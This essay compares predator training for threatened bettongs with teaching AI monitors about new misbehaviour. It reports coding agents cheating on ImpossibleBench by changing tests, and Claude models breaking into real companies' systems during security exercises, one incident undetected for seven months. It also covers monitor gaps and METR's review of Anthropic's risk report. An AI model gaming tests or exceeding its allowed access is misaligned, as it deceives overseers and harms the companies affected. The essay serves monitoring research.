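- They would add predators gradually, and finally release trained and untrained animals together to compare how long they lived.

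The more prey the predators kill under this plan, the more the population should change, but a threatened species has few animals to lose.

West, Letnic and colleagues (2017), in *Predator exposure improves anti-predator responses in a threatened mammal*, tested the idea on burrowing bettongs in South Australia. The animals came from islands that had been largely free of mammalian predators for more than 7,000 years. In October 2014 the researchers moved 352 of them into a fenced 26-square-kilometre area with one feral cat, and in mid-2015 they added five more cats. They moved ten other bettongs, fitted with radio collars, into an area without cats as controls.

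To measure wariness, a researcher walked towards a bettong at night and recorded how close they got before it fled. Six months after the move, this distance had changed by about the same amount in both groups. By 12 months, it had increased by about 18 metres more in the bettongs living with cats than in the controls, and the gap was the same at 18 months. The difference seems to have developed quickly, because the five extra cats had been there for only two to four months when the researchers first saw it.

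West and colleagues measured the same animals before and after, so the change shows that individual bettongs learned, not just that the bold ones died. The cats are known to have killed only two of the collared bettongs. But the final comparison had only seven animals in each group, and only one area with cats and one without, so some other difference between the areas could have contributed. The bettongs living with cats also approached food more slowly, though they did not spend more time on the lookout while they ate.

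A bettong that flees sooner from a person might have become warier of everything, without recognising cats in particular. Steindler, Blumstein and colleagues (2020), in *Exposure to a novel predator induces visual predator recognition by naïve prey*, report that bettongs living with cats did come to recognise them by sight. Stepkovitch, Van der Weyde and colleagues (2024), in *Reintroducing native predators improves antipredator responses in naïve prey*, report that native predators can have a similar effect.

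West and colleagues did not test whether warier bettongs live longer. The best evidence on survival comes from a later study at the University of New South Wales. *Predator exposure can help vulnerable species survive in the wild* (UNSW, 2019) reports that animals that had lived with predators survived better in the first 40 days after a move to a new site. This is encouraging, but 40 days is too short to show that a population will last for many years.

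### Six examples for an LLM judge

A developer can teach an LLM judge about a new kind of misbehaviour without retraining it by adding a few examples to its instructions. Zhong and colleagues tried this with ImpossibleBench. They spent less than ten minutes picking six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's map and added a comment to most explaining what was wrong. They then compared four judges with and without the examples. The last two columns give recall at a false alarm rate of 5%.

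| Judge | AUROC without | AUROC with | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.9% | 71.2% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90.5% | 90.7% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with extended reasoning | 96.7% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, had the largest gain in AUROC, 6.5 points, but at this false alarm rate it caught nothing with or without the examples, probably because it gave its highest scores to too many honest runs. Only GPT-4.1 gained recall. The strongest judge went from missing one cheat in seven to missing two in five. Its AUROC fell as well, so resetting the threshold would not fully reverse the loss.

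Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have led the strongest judge to look for those tricks instead of reasoning more broadly. The instructions warned that the list was incomplete, but this did not prevent the loss. To test this explanation, one could report recall separately for cheating that resembles the six examples and cheating that does not. The researchers also used only one set of examples, so a different set might have helped the strongest judge or harmed the weaker ones.

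The cheating also wasn't really new to the judges, because even without the examples, their instructions told them to look for cheating and said that changing the tests was never acceptable. The experiment with the history lookup did involve something the judge had overlooked, but it covered only one case. To measure properly how fast a judge learns, researchers would need to choose a kind of misbehaviour it usually misses, give it one example, then five, then 20, and measure recall and false alarms each time.

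A few examples can be enough to teach a detector, as 20 harmless Swahili conversations were for Feng and colleagues' novelty detector, but they can also make a detector overgeneralise, as Akhi's 24 attacks did. A developer who teaches a judge about copied repairs should therefore include examples of programmers who consult a project's history honestly, or the judge may start to flag every programmer who consults the history.

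### How a first case reaches the monitor

Someone still has to look for the first case, and in a company this depends on how people organise the work. In one well-documented example, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of exercises in which it thought a model could have reached the internet.

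That search missed a set of records, which staff found in August 2026 only because they were gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks. The records contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. No monitor had revealed it in the intervening seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million records, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

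Once people know what they are looking for, they can search an enormous archive quickly. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a good sign that the method works. But the first pass kept only records with signs of internet access, so the result is not evidence about other kinds of serious misbehaviour. The search also relied on Claude to judge those records, and some of Anthropic's monitors had already failed to recognise parts of these incidents.

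### An outside review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also assesses the danger its models pose, including the risk that they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developer did not intend. It argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both present everywhere and unnoticed. If people know about the misalignment, or if it appears only in certain situations, the report considers it "likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. If the misalignment is both unknown and present everywhere, the report considers this only "somewhat likely".

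METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or to training that had made the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

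Finding nothing is less reassuring when the methods might fail to detect a higher risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's models have a serious hidden fault, and its checks would find it nine times in ten. If the checks find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would find the fault only three times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 7%.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

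The terms have since changed. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement that Anthropic announced on October 15. Six people from METR now have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their analysis. Reviewers with this access could look for misbehaviour that the company has not thought of, instead of assessing only what it chose to write down.

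They could also check that the monitors are running, since better training would not have helped in two cases that Anthropic disclosed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the assessment, describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the other case, in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nothing monitored them.

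### Whether the first case is survivable

Learning from the first case found is useful only if the damage done by then is bearable, which depends on how long discovery takes. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and ten of these involve a new kind of misbehaviour that no monitor flags. Reviewers who read 1,000 random tasks a day would need 100 days, on average, to find one. By then there would have been about 1,000 cases. A tool that cut the reading needed to a tenth would reduce this to ten days and 100 cases. If the developers then took five days to update the monitor, another 50 cases would follow.

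For some kinds of misbehaviour, 150 cases would be acceptable. For example, if the agents had exaggerated how thoroughly they tested their programs, the company could test the programs again. But if each case destroyed records that had no backup, even one would be too many, so faster learning would not help. Anthropic's assessment likewise treats reversible and irreversible threats separately.

Prey populations face the same limit. A fish can learn about a predator from chemicals released by an injured neighbour's skin, but only after the predator has attacked the neighbour. A large fish population can withstand such losses, while an island with a dozen birds left has none to spare. This is why Moseby and colleagues insist on keeping a second population behind a fence, and on deciding how many deaths are too many before they let the first cat in. A developer can take similar precautions with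 a new agent by giving it work whose mistakes people can undo and deciding in advance which failures will take it out of service.
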